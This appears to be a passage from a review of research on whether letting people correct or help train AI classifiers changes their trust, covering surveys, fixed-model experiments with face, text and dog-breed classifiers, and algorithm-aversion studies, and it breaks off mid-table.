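Participants trusted models from data scientists slightly more, but mainly when the AI also made the final decision. In those cases, they rated the process 0.2 to 0.4 points higher for trustworthiness, technical competence and how much they liked it. When a chef or a judge made the final decision, who trained the model had no effect on ratings of trustworthiness or liking, and changed ratings of technical competence by only 0.15 points. Ashoori and Weisz conclude that people want a human involved somewhere in the process, either during training or when the decision is made.

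The evidence for this pattern is weak. The effect of the combination had a partial eta squared below 0.01, and its p-values were 0.04 and 0.05. Seven factors form 21 pairs, so about one pair would reach that level by chance for any one rating.

The respondents also did not train anything themselves. The trainers in the descriptions were professionals, and some respondents gave that as their reason for trusting the model. They might have trusted it less if they had read that members of the public had trained it. Information about training and testing had a much larger effect than the trainer's identity, and a company can publish such information without involving users in the training.

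### Public acceptance and the wish for a say

Public acceptance of AI in important decisions was already falling before the most recent polls. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed representative samples of Swiss adults before and after the launch of ChatGPT, with 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents rated the use of AI for seven tasks, from detecting fake news to deciding whether to release a prisoner. Across all seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, while "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and its publicity played a part, but two surveys cannot separate their effect from that of other events in between.

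More recent American surveys found similar results. In a June 2026 survey cited by the research company SSRS, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that views of AI have become more negative while its use has increased.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. But fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all in those decisions. These findings are compatible, because someone can welcome a chatbot's help with a letter and still object to an algorithm deciding parole.

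People want human control over such decisions. When Baumann and colleagues asked who should make each one, the share of respondents who chose humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Most still preferred some combination of human and AI, although that share fell from 72% to 67%. The options covered only outcome control, the power to change or overrule an algorithm's output, and not process control, the power to influence how an algorithm is built, for instance through its training.

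Other surveys asked about a third kind of influence, over whether an organisation uses AI at all. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, which draws on the same June 2026 survey, reports that 63% of adults want more say over whether AI is used in their care, while only 21% are comfortable with the say they have.

Workers gave similar answers about new technology in general. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, based on a survey of more than 18,000 working adults in the United States, reports that 71% think they and their colleagues should have some or a lot of influence over its adoption, but only 37% say they have that much. Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) reports that between 53% and 57% of workers at every level of education want more influence.

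Gallup also found that 58% of employees with a lot of influence were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 24% of those with none. Influence may well make people happier at work, but employers who consult their staff may also treat them well in other ways, and senior employees may have both more influence and better pay. Job satisfaction is also different from acceptance of the technology.

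None of these surveys asked whether people want to help train an AI system. A patient who wants the right to refuse an AI diagnosis may not want to spend time labelling X-rays. People can also tell an interviewer they want more influence without giving anything up, so experiments in which they choose between algorithms are a better test of how much they value it.

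## Experiments in which people correct an image detector that does not learn

The consultants whom Yang and colleagues interviewed believed that clients trusted a model more when they had helped build it. This is hard to test by comparing people who help train a system with people who only use it, because real training also changes the system. People who have corrected a spam filter for a week may end up with a better filter than people who have not, and may trust it more only because it makes fewer mistakes.

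Using a fixed model avoids this difficulty. The researchers set all its outputs in advance, show everyone the same ones, and tell some participants that the system is learning from their corrections. Any difference in trust between these participants and the others therefore cannot be due to the system performing better.

The method relies on deception, so it works only if participants believe what they are told. A fixed model also cannot respond to a particular correction, so someone who tells it that a dog's face is not a human face may see it make the same mistake a minute later.

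### What psychology predicted

Research on human groups suggests that involvement should raise trust, at least when people's input has some effect. People think better of a decision when they have had a say in it, which psychologists call the voice effect. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) found that members of decision-making teams trusted a leader more, and were more confident that the decision was right, if the leader actively considered their input. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996) found a similar effect for decision procedures. In both studies, having a say backfired when the decision-makers ignored the input.

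Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected people to react to a machine in the same way. They predicted that people who corrected a system would trust it more than people who gave no corrections if the system then improved, and less if it stayed the same or got worse.

### Correcting a face detector

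Honeycutt and colleagues told participants that an AI system was finding human faces in photographs and drawing a box around each one. In fact, the researchers had placed the boxes by hand. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. In each round, 20 showed people and 10 showed other things, such as animals or empty scenery. The detector got 18 of the 90 photographs wrong, either by missing a face or by putting a box around something else.

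The 153 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them judged whether the detector had got each photograph right, and 78 also corrected its errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told these 78 that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so. They told the other 75 that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

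Each participant also saw one of three trends in accuracy. The total number of errors was always the same:

| Trend | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 70% (9 errors) | 80% (6 errors) | 90% (3 errors) |
| Constant | 80% (6 errors) | 80% (6 errors) | 80% (6 errors) |
| Falling | 90% (3 errors) | 80% (6 errors) | 70% (9 errors) |

There were six groups of about 25 people, one for each combination of the two kinds of participation and the three trends. After each round, participants estimated how accurate the detector had been. At the end, they rated three statements about trust on a seven-point scale: that the system was reliable, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow what it did.

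People who corrected errors thought the detector was less accurate, and trusted it less, than people who only judged the photographs. Honeycutt and colleagues tested both differences with an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

F = (SS_effect / df_effect) / (SS_error / df_error)

Here df stands for degrees of freedom. For a comparison of two conditions, df_effect is 1, and df_error is the number of participants minus the number of groups, or 153 − 6 = 147. If corrections had no effect, F would usually be close to 1. With samples of this size, a value above about 3.9 is significant at the usual 5% level. For estimated accuracy F was 6.99, with a generalized eta squared of 0.035. For trust it was 7.61, which also gives the size of the effect:

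η² = F / (F + df_error) = 7.61 / (7.61 + 147) ≈ 0.049

By the usual convention, both effects are between small and medium. If trust ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen participant who had corrected errors trusted the detector less than a randomly chosen participant who had not.

The trend in accuracy did not change this result. Participants noticed the trends, and those who corrected errors judged the trends much as the others did. Those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system had used their corrections properly than those who saw it stay constant. They felt more heard, but the rise in accuracy did not offset the loss of trust. This is evidence against extending the voice effect to machines, although with groups of 25, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the trends.

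The experiment comes close to a fair test of whether involvement raises acceptance, since everyone saw equally good outputs and only some people believed they were training the system. But it measured acceptance narrowly. Two of the three trust statements were largely about how well the detector performed, so people who thought it less accurate would naturally rate it lower. Nobody had to decide whether to use the detector or follow its advice, and few participants probably had any personal interest in finding faces in a stranger's photographs. A team member who has to live with a leader's decision has much more reason to care about being heard.

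The supposed training also differed from interactive machine learning as Amershi and colleagues defined it. Participants gave 30 answers before the first supposed update and 30 more before the second, so they could not make a single correction and immediately see its result.

### Whether it matters that people believe the system is learning

Those who corrected errors in 2020 had several experiences that the others did not. They drew and deleted boxes, believed that the system was learning, and sat through the pauses. Any of these could have lowered their trust. In a follow-up, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the act of correcting from the belief that the system was learning. They used the same detector, now with a constant accuracy of 80%, and analysed four groups with 107 people in total:

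| | Told that the system updates between rounds | Told that answers go to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Only judge each photograph | New group | Group from 2020 |
| Judge and correct | Group from 2020 | New group |

Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference to any measure. For estimated accuracy, F was only 0.17. The effect of correcting errors was less clear than before, and appeared on a different measure:

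| Measure | Effect of correcting in 2020 (153 people) | Effect of correcting in 2026 (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower (F = 6.99) | No significant difference (F = 3.71) |
| Trust | Lower (F = 7.61) | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the three rounds | No significant difference | More negative (F = 3.95) |

Honeycutt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.050 for estimated accuracy, but an F of 3.71 with 103 degrees of freedom corresponds to about 0.057. Estimated accuracy fell just short of the significance threshold, an F of about 3.93, and perceived change barely passed it, so the difference between the two results means little. Testing three measures also made it more likely that at least one would be significant by chance.

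In the 2026 experiment, the detector's accuracy never changed and the difference in trust was not significant. Honeycutt and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that giving feedback on objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That is a fair summary of only the 2020 experiment. Later in the paper, they summarize the new results more accurately and name perceived change as the main finding.

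The follow-up does not refute the earlier result either, because an experiment with only 107 people would miss an effect on trust as large as the one in 2020 more than a third of the time. Two of its four groups also came from the first experiment, so it is not an independent repetition. When the researchers measured the effect of correcting, each side of the comparison had one old and one new group, so any general shift in attitudes to AI between the two dates should roughly cancel out. But such a shift could hide or imitate a combined effect, such as a drop in trust from correcting that occurs only among people who expected an update.

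The finding about belief is less certain than an F of 0.17 suggests. Honeycutt and colleagues checked whether people believed the story by asking those who had heard about the updates whether the system correctly used their feedback. The average answer was 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, with a standard deviation of 1.56. This near-neutral average and wide spread suggest that many participants were unsure or disagreed. Some may have doubted that the system was learning at all, and others may have thought it was learning badly. The promise of updates made little difference in this experiment, but people who firmly believed such a promise might react more strongly.

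### Why correcting errors might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. Participants could move on at once when they agreed with the detector, but had to delete or draw a box when they disagreed. The detector was wrong on only a fifth of the photographs, but those probably took much more than a fifth of the participants' effort. When participants later estimated its accuracy, they may have recalled the errors more readily than the photographs it got right.

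Other experiments have found that errors strongly affect trust even when nobody has to correct them. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid. Over 40 rounds, the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. If errors already affect trust more than correct answers do, anything that makes errors more memorable could lower trust considerably.

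The effect of an error also depends on how obvious it is. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after it made a mistake that even someone with little expertise could confidently recognise. Mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot reduced that willingness less. Participants also avoided human advisers who had made blatant mistakes.

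A box around a dog is an obvious mistake. Such mistakes may explain why, in the 2026 experiment, people's estimates of the detector's accuracy fell between the first and third rounds although its real accuracy stayed at 80%. But obvious mistakes alone cannot explain why, in 2020, people who corrected errors thought less of the detector than people who only judged them, since both groups saw equally obvious errors. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that this effect may occur only when errors are obvious, because they did not find it in two experiments where people gave more subjective feedback on a text classifier.

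Participants who corrected errors probably did not notice more of them than the other participants did, because everyone had to judge every photograph. The researchers also excluded the few participants who recognised fewer than 75% of the detector's errors or fewer than 75% of its correct answers.

The researchers did not test participants' memory directly, for example by asking how many errors they remembered or by showing them some of the photographs again and asking which ones the detector had got wrong. One result from 2020 also fits the memory explanation poorly. Participants who saw accuracy fall had seen nine errors just before they answered the trust questions, compared with three for those who saw it rise. If trust depended on how easily errors came to mind, the first group should have trusted the detector less, but whether accuracy rose or fell had no significant effect on trust.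 Perhaps first impressions offset the effect of the later errors, because the first group had seen only three errors in the first round.

There are other possible explanations:

- **Effort.** Drawing boxes is a chore, and Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have resented it. Resentment would more naturally make people dislike a system than make them think it inaccurate, but an annoyed person may give low ratings for everything.
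- **Waiting.** In 2020, only the people who corrected errors had to wait between rounds. In the follow-up, everyone who heard about the updates had to wait, including people who corrected nothing, and this made no significant difference. Waiting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. It is still possible that the pauses lowered trust while the promise of updates raised it, since the experiment always combined the two.
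- **Instructions.** People who corrected errors first went through a tutorial on how to do so, which may have led them to expect a faulty system.
- **Compulsion.** Participants had to correct every error they saw. In most real systems, people can ignore a mistake or fix only the ones that bother them, and a person who chooses to correct an error may feel more in control than one who has to.

A further experiment could test whether memory or effort causes the loss of trust by making people work equally hard on the detector's correct answers, for instance by having them trace every box that was already in the right place. If memory is the cause, the loss of trust should shrink, because correct answers would be as memorable as errors. If effort is the cause, the loss should persist or get worse. Making corrections optional would be easier, but the results would be harder to interpret, because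 people who volunteered corrections might have started with a different level of trust in the system.

The cause matters for designers because a company could address compulsion by making feedback optional, but if the cause is memory, even willing users would come to underrate a system they corrected. Honeycutt and colleagues suggested in 2020 that systems might instead learn from people's ordinary behaviour, as search engines learn from clicks. That would avoid drawing attention to errors, but it would also give up the deliberate involvement that was supposed to win people over. They also suggested explaining the system's answers, or warning users when they spend a disproportionate amount of time on its weaknesses. They tested none of these remedies in the face experiments.

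### When the system chooses the hard cases

People who help train a system may also get a poor impression of it because of the examples they label. In active learning, these are usually the ones for which the system's predictions are least certain, and so most likely to be wrong.

*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada et al., 2020) tested how this affects trust, using another fixed model. The researchers told participants on Mechanical Turk that they would be training a classifier to distinguish two breeds of dog. To make the simulated classifier realistic, the researchers had first asked 120 other people to identify the same photographs, many at reduced resolution. If 75% of those people got a photograph right, the classifier was 75% confident about it and had a 75% chance of giving the right answer.

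Each of the 605 participants then confirmed or changed the classifier's answers for 25 photographs. Some saw only photographs on which it had low confidence, some saw only high-confidence ones, and the rest saw a mixture in one of three orders. A progress bar then ran for about ten seconds while the classifier supposedly learned from this feedback. Finally, participants judged its answers for 25 new photographs and rated how much they trusted it. The new photographs had the same mixture of easy and hard cases for every group.

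| Photographs during training | Answers changed in the test | Trust during the test (1–7) | Trust afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 |
| Low to high confidence | 18% | 5.62 | 4.46 |
| Random order | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 |
| High to low confidence | 17% | 5.51 | 4.55 |
| High confidence only | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 |

People who had trained the classifier on its hardest cases trusted it least and changed twice as many of its answers as people who had trained it on the easiest ones. They also thought it more deceptive than did people who had seen only easy cases. Iuzzolino and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying the classifier's confidence, from no display to scatter plots, but the type of display made much less difference than the choice of photographs.

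People can lose trust in this way without misremembering anything. Someone who sees only hard cases sees the classifier make more mistakes, and may reasonably conclude that it is not very good, but this conclusion is wrong because the sample is unrepresentative. In the face experiments, however, everyone saw the same number of errors. An active learning system that asks for corrections could therefore lower trust both by selecting examples that it tends to get wrong and by making people correct them. The people who taught the robot Simon also somewhat underestimated its accuracy after it had asked them questions.

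However, the group with the lowest trust may not have been the worst judges. On average, between 71% and 82% of people in the preliminary study had identified a photograph correctly, depending on the breeds, so the simulated classifier must have been wrong on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the test photographs. People who had seen only hard cases changed 22% of its answers, close to that error rate. Those who had seen only easy cases changed 11%, so they must have accepted many wrong answers. The number of changes does not show whether people changed the right answers, but it suggests that choosing easy cases to protect trust could make people rely on a system too much.

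Every participant took part in the supposed training, so this experiment cannot show whether being involved affected how much people trusted the classifier. Iuzzolino and colleagues conclude that designers who need users' long-term trust should consider asking them about a mix of easy and hard cases, because a model learns very little from easy ones alone. Their classifier did not learn, so they could not measure how much such a mix would reduce accuracy.

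## Experiments with text classifiers and practice training

A misplaced box on a photograph shows that a detector has failed but not why. Text classifiers are easier to explain because many rely on individual words, which a person can inspect and object to. Experiments with text can therefore compare feedback on labels with feedback on features. In most of these experiments, giving feedback did not lower trust, whereas correcting the face detector had.

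### An email sorter, weak and strong

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people on Mechanical Turk to imagine having to sort their boss's email. A classifier predicted whether each message was about hockey or baseball, and participants had to decide whether the classifier was worth using. Each participant reviewed 20 messages. A third of participants gave no feedback, a third gave label feedback by confirming or correcting each prediction, and a third gave feature feedback by naming the three most useful words in each message and the sport they indicated.

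Half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three most important words in the message. The researchers calculated the importance of a word w as

importance = |p(w | baseball) − p(w | hockey)|

Here p(w | baseball) is the classifier's estimate of the word's frequency in messages about baseball. A word scores zero if it is equally common in both kinds of message.

The experiment had six groups of about 30 people, one for each combination of two levels of explanation and three levels of feedback. Everyone, including those who gave no feedback, told the researchers which sport each message was about. They were right 91% of the time, unsure 8% and wrong 1%.

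The researchers ran the experiment twice. The weak classifier had learned from only 16 messages. It was 76.5% accurate in tests and got 15 of the 20 messages right. The strong one had learned from 200, was 94.4% accurate and got 18 right. Both were fixed models. The researchers told people who gave feedback that the classifier would use it after they had finished all 20 messages, but nobody saw any predictions from an updated version. The table shows how many people agreed that they would trust the classifier with their boss's email:

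| Explanation | Feedback | Weak classifier (178 people) | Strong classifier (180 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 57% | 90% |
| No | Labels | 73% | 70% |
| No | Features | 77% | 63% |
| Yes | None | 30% | 73% |
| Yes | Labels | 38% | 77% |
| Yes | Features | 45% | 83% |

Both kinds of feedback significantly raised trust in the weak classifier and reduced frustration with it, and feature feedback also made people more willing to use it. Of the people who saw explanations but could not give feedback, 73% expected the classifier to frustrate them, compared with 23% of those who gave feature feedback and saw no explanations.

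The F values that Smith-Renner and colleagues report also give the size of each effect:

partial η² = (F × df_effect) / (F × df_effect + df_error)

For the effect of feedback on trust, F is 4.27 with 2 and 172 degrees of freedom, so partial eta squared is 8.54 / 180.54, or about 0.047. The same calculation gives the other figures for the weak classifier:

| Measure | Effect of feedback | Effect of explanations |
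|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Lower (0.084) | Higher (0.104) |
| Trust | Higher (0.047) | Lower (0.078) |
| Willingness to use it | Higher (0.042) | Lower (0.102) |

The researchers converted the ratings to ranks before testing them, so these figures are shares of the variation in ranks. Feedback affected trust about as much as it did in the 2020 face experiment, but in the opposite direction.

The harm from explanations was greater than the benefit from feedback, probably because a classifier trained on 16 messages picks up many words by accident. Of the people who saw the words it highlighted, 81% thought it was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw only its predictions. The strong classifier's explanations made a better impression, with 80% of the people who saw them saying it was good enough, compared with 65% of those who did not.

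In one contrary result, people who gave feature feedback rated the weak classifier's accuracy lower than people who gave none. The effect is modest (partial η² = 0.052), and it does not show in the share of people who agreed that the classifier could tell the two sports apart, which was about 85% with feature feedback and 80% without. Any drop must therefore lie in how strongly people agreed.

People can trust a classifier more while thinking it less accurate if the two ratings refer to different times. The accuracy statement was about what the classifier was able to do, while the trust statement was about what people would do if they used it. Someone who had just spent 20 messages teaching it may have been thinking of the improved version when rating their trust. In the face experiments, by contrast, people rated a detector that had supposedly already learned from them twice, so they had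 seen what their corrections achieved.

With the strong classifier, neither feedback nor explanations had a consistent effect on trust, but the effect of each depended on the other (F = 5.69, partial η² = 0.061). The only significant difference between two groups was among people who saw no explanations, where those who gave feature feedback trusted the classifier less than those who gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that designers should not ask for detailed feedback without offering an explanation. Among people who gave feature feedback, 83% of those who saw explanations trusted the classifier, compared with 63% of those who saw none. This difference is consistent with the advice but was not significant, so the evidence for the advice is weaker than its wording suggests.

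People who have to suggest 60 words to a classifier that is nearly always right may wonder what is wrong with it or resent the work. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found a similar drawback when there was little to fix. Inviting feedback gave people a stronger sense of agency, but it reduced usability for White users when the AI's performance was unbiased.

### Why people expected improvement without giving feedback

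Many people expected the email classifier to get better even when they had not taught it anything. Among the 60 people who gave the weak classifier no feedback, 47% thought it would do better on the next set of messages, compared with 59% of those who gave label feedback and 76% of those who gave feature feedback. After seeing a message that the classifier had got wrong, 53% of those who had given no feedback thought the classifier would now get it right.

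Explanations made no significant difference to how much improvement people expected, although Smith-Renner and colleagues had suspected that they would raise expectations, because a person who can explain a mistake usually learns from it. Participants' reasons suggest a general belief that AI systems learn by running. Seventeen of the 60 thought the classifier would learn from its own mistakes, and one wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Only 13% recognised that it had nothing to learn from. The setting may have encouraged the mistake, since even these participants had given the researchers the right answer for nearly every message and could have assumed that the classifier would receive it.

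This belief complicates experiments that compare people who think they are training a system with people who do not. If half of the second group assumes the system is learning anyway, the comparison will understate any effect of believing in updates. That may be one reason telling people about updates made so little difference in the face experiments.

People who gave feedback to the weak classifier correctly expected it to improve. After the experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to a copy of the classifier. For label feedback, they added the 20 messages to its training data. For feature feedback, they raised the weight of each suggested word by 20% for the sport the participant named and lowered it by 20% for the other sport.

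| | Before feedback | After label feedback | After feature feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong classifier | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Among people who used the strong classifier, those who gave feature feedback expected the most improvement, although the classifier had little room to improve. The test messages came from the same collection as the training messages, so these gains in accuracy do not measure robustness.

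In both experiments, participants in every group thought it important to be able to give feedback, with average ratings of 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7. Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that these ratings do not show how often people would give feedback in practice.

### A classifier for history and computing textbooks

Honeycutt and colleagues followed their face experiments with two on text. Participants reviewed a classifier that predicted whether a passage came from a history or computer science textbook. The classifier also listed the five words that contributed most to its answer.

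The researchers wanted the classifier to have flaws that people could recognise. They trained it on only the first 70% of each book, which left out words that appear only in later chapters. This affected the history book most, because its chapters are chronological. They also reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as signs of history.

Each participant reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier was right about 80% of them in every round. There were three levels of feedback:

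- **None.** Participants rated how relevant the five words were, but the researchers told them that their answers were for quality control.
- **Decision.** Participants corrected wrong predictions and rated the words, and the researchers told them that the classifier would learn from this between rounds.
- **Explanation.** Participants did the same and could also replace or reorder the words.

As before, the classifier did not really learn, and the people who gave feedback had to wait 45 seconds between rounds. The first of the two experiments used 144 workers from Mechanical Turk and the second used 94 computing students at the University of Florida. The table gives the main results:

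| | Crowd workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of feedback on trust | None found (F = 0.85, p = 0.43) | None found (F = 1.51, p = 0.23) |
| Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | None found (F = 0.95, p = 0.39) | None found (F = 0.87, p = 0.42) |
| Change in estimated accuracy over the three rounds | Rose (η² = 0.166) | Rose (η² = 0.045) |

The test of the students' trust seems to include ten students who had been excluded. Its degrees of freedom for error are 101, which implies 104 students in three groups, the number before the researchers excluded ten for failing to recognise enough of the classifier's errors or correct answers. For estimated accuracy, the degrees of freedom are 91, which matches the 94 students who remained. The F value for trust would have to be about 3.1 to be significant, so leaving out the ten would probably not change the conclusion. The reported age range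 of 26 to 66 is also odd for a group that included undergraduates, and it is the same as the range in the face experiment.

These two experiments do not rule out a loss of trust. If changing the words had lowered trust by as much as correcting boxes did in 2020, the experiment with crowd workers would still have missed the effect about 40% of the time and the one with students about half the time. There is roughly a one in five chance that both would have missed it.

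The clearest result is that people thought the classifier was improving when it was not. This happened at every level of feedback, even among people who had no reason to think it was learning. Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with students, partly because the crowd workers had all seen the passages in the same order, which might have created this impression. The students saw the passages in varied orders and still thought the classifier improved, but the effect was much smaller. The original order, or some difference between workers and students, therefore probably explains part of the workers' impression.

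Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people came to accept the classifier's reasoning as they read its lists of words. The students did rate the words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. The widespread belief that AI systems learn by running could have the same effect, since people who expect improvement may notice correct answers sooner than they notice that errors are as common as before. Either way, the students' trust became less well calibrated as they gained experience.

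### Practice training for a self-driving car

In all of these experiments, people saw a system's answers while they gave feedback. Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021), in *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, had people label training data for AI systems whose answers they never saw. The 35 participants believed that they were training driving assistants to recognise things on the road. Each participant trained four assistants, in varying order:

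| | Pick out or list objects | Also draw a box around each object |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers decide what to label, such as stop signs | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |
| Participants label whatever they think is relevant | Assistant 3 | Assistant 4 |

After labelling the images for each assistant, participants rated how comfortable they would feel in a self-driving car that used the assistant and how capable they thought the car would be. The researchers compared these ratings with those for a ready-trained assistant, whose training images participants had only looked through.

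Assistant 4, for which people chose the objects and drew the boxes, had the best results. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised comfort by 0.10 over the ready-trained assistant, compared with 0.02 for Assistant 3 (p = 0.028). Perceived capability rose by 0.09 for Assistant 4 and fell by 0.02 for Assistant 3 (p = 0.009). When participants had to choose which of the five assistants they trusted most, 51% chose Assistant 4. But when the researchers decided what to label, more precise labelling was not associated with significantly more comfort.

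The paper's title claims more than this comparison can support. All participants rated the ready-trained assistant first, before trying any labelling, so any later increase in ratings could come from growing familiarity with the task. Familiarity cannot easily explain the difference between Assistants 3 and 4, because their order varied. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that people prefer some ways of taking part to others. Participants also reported some experience of training AI models, rating it 3.1 out of 6 on average.

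Their greater comfort was not based on evidence of how the assistants performed. For signs outside the researchers' own categories, such as "no left turn", participants' confidence rose by 18 percentage points for Assistant 4 and fell by about 3 points for Assistant 2. It is sensible to expect more from a system with precise and varied training data, but a passenger in a real car would need to know whether the assistant could recognise the sign. This kind of practice training might make her confident before anyone had checked.

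Drawing boxes was associated with lower trust in the 2020 face experiment but with more comfort in the driving-assistant study. In the face experiment, people drew boxes to correct mistakes they had just seen, while the people who trained the driving assistants drew them on untouched photographs and saw no mistakes. This makes it less likely that the effort of drawing boxes alone puts people off a system, and fits better with the idea that working on errors makes them memorable. The comparison is loose, however, because the questions differed between the two studies, and people may mind drawing boxes less when they can decide what to put in them.

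### Whether it matters that answers are a matter of opinion

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between their face and text experiments to how subjective the feedback was. Whether a photograph shows a face has a right answer, so people who correct the detector are fixing its errors. The choice of the five words that best identify a passage is partly a matter of opinion, so people who change the list are bringing the classifier closer to their own judgment. On this account, correcting errors lowers trust, while adjusting the classifier to match one's own judgment does not and may even raise it.

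Some evidence is consistent with the idea that involving people increases trust when the task is subjective. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 people evaluated a system that flagged hate speech and messages about suicide, a task that often calls for judgement. Being able to give the algorithm feedback increased their sense of agency, which in turn increased their trust. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, people who added their own terms to the AI's list of words trusted it as much as a human editor. But the experiment didn't include a task with objective answers, so it cannot show that subjectivity was the reason.

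Control over matters of taste does not always make people much happier. In *The illusion of control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a social media feed that had control settings, even if the settings did nothing useful. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested this again with 762 American adults in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. A slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but actually shuffled them raised satisfaction only slightly. They estimate that providing a setting added about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the original study. Only 28% of the people who had the fake slider used it. This evidence is only indirect, because adjusting a feed is not the same as training a model.

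The email experiments are more direct evidence against the explanation. Whether a message is about hockey or baseball has a right answer, and participants almost always gave it, so label feedback should have lowered trust in the weak classifier, but it raised trust instead. Choosing the most useful words is more subjective, yet this kind of feedback lowered trust in the strong classifier when people saw no explanation.

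The textbook experiments are also a poor test. The people who gave only decision feedback corrected objectively wrong answers, much like the people who corrected the face detector, but they did not report less trust than people who gave no feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within one experiment. They also note that the textbook classifier explained its answers while the face detector did not, and that this may have contributed to the difference.

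They count the dog-breed experiment by Iuzzolino and colleagues as further evidence that correcting objective errors lowers trust, but that experiment lacked a comparison group that gave no corrections.

How people divided their effort may explain the results better. In the face experiment, most of the extra work concerned errors. In both sets of text experiments, people who gave feedback on words could do so for every message or passage, including those the classifier had got right. Label feedback did not draw much attention to errors either, since changing a label from hockey to baseball took only a moment. If people remember the errors they work on, this would explain why trust fell with the face detector but not with the textbook classifier. It would not explain why feedback raised trust in the weak email classifier. A more likely cause there is that people expected an update they had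 not yet seen.

A direct test would keep the material and effort the same and change only what the classifier predicts. One group could correct a classifier that predicts which film a review is about, and another could correct one that predicts whether the review is funny. Both groups would disagree with the same number of predictions, and neither would see explanations for them. If subjectivity is the deciding factor, only the first group should trust its classifier less than people who just read the predictions.

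## Experiments on choosing an algorithm that people can adjust or help to design

The experiments on fixed models mostly asked people how much they trusted a system. In experiments on algorithm aversion, participants instead choose whether an algorithm's forecasts or their own will determine their pay, so anyone who rejects a better algorithm can expect to earn less. Most of these experiments let some participants change the algorithm's forecasts (outcome control). A few let them decide something about the algorithm's training (process control).

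### Why people reject algorithms that outperform them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" in their paper *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, participants who knew nothing about an algorithm's record mostly chose to use it. After seeing it make forecasts, including mistakes, participants were much more likely to prefer a human, even if they had just seen the algorithm do better. They also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

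In an early draft of a later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues describe beliefs that may explain this. People tend to think that algorithms are better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and noticing exceptions to a rule. Someone who believes this can accept that an algorithm is better on average and still expect it to be wrong in a particular case. She may most dislike being unable to step in when she expects an error. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a systematic review that also lists a lack of perceived control among five main causes of algorithm aversion.

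### Paid forecasts with an adjustable algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 real high school students and predicted the student's percentile rank on a standardized maths test. Analysts had built a statistical model that used the same nine facts, and the researchers told all participants that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

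In a laboratory experiment, 288 people made forecasts and earned a $5 bonus if their average error was up to five points, with $1 less for each further five points. Before starting, three groups chose whether to use a model's forecasts or rely entirely on their own. If they chose the model, one group could not change its forecasts, another could change all of them slightly, and the third could change half of them by any amount. A fourth group was not given this choice, and its members saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

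An online experiment with 816 workers from Mechanical Turk then varied the size of the permitted change. The table shows how many people chose the model and how far those who chose it moved its forecasts:

| Experiment | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% | – |
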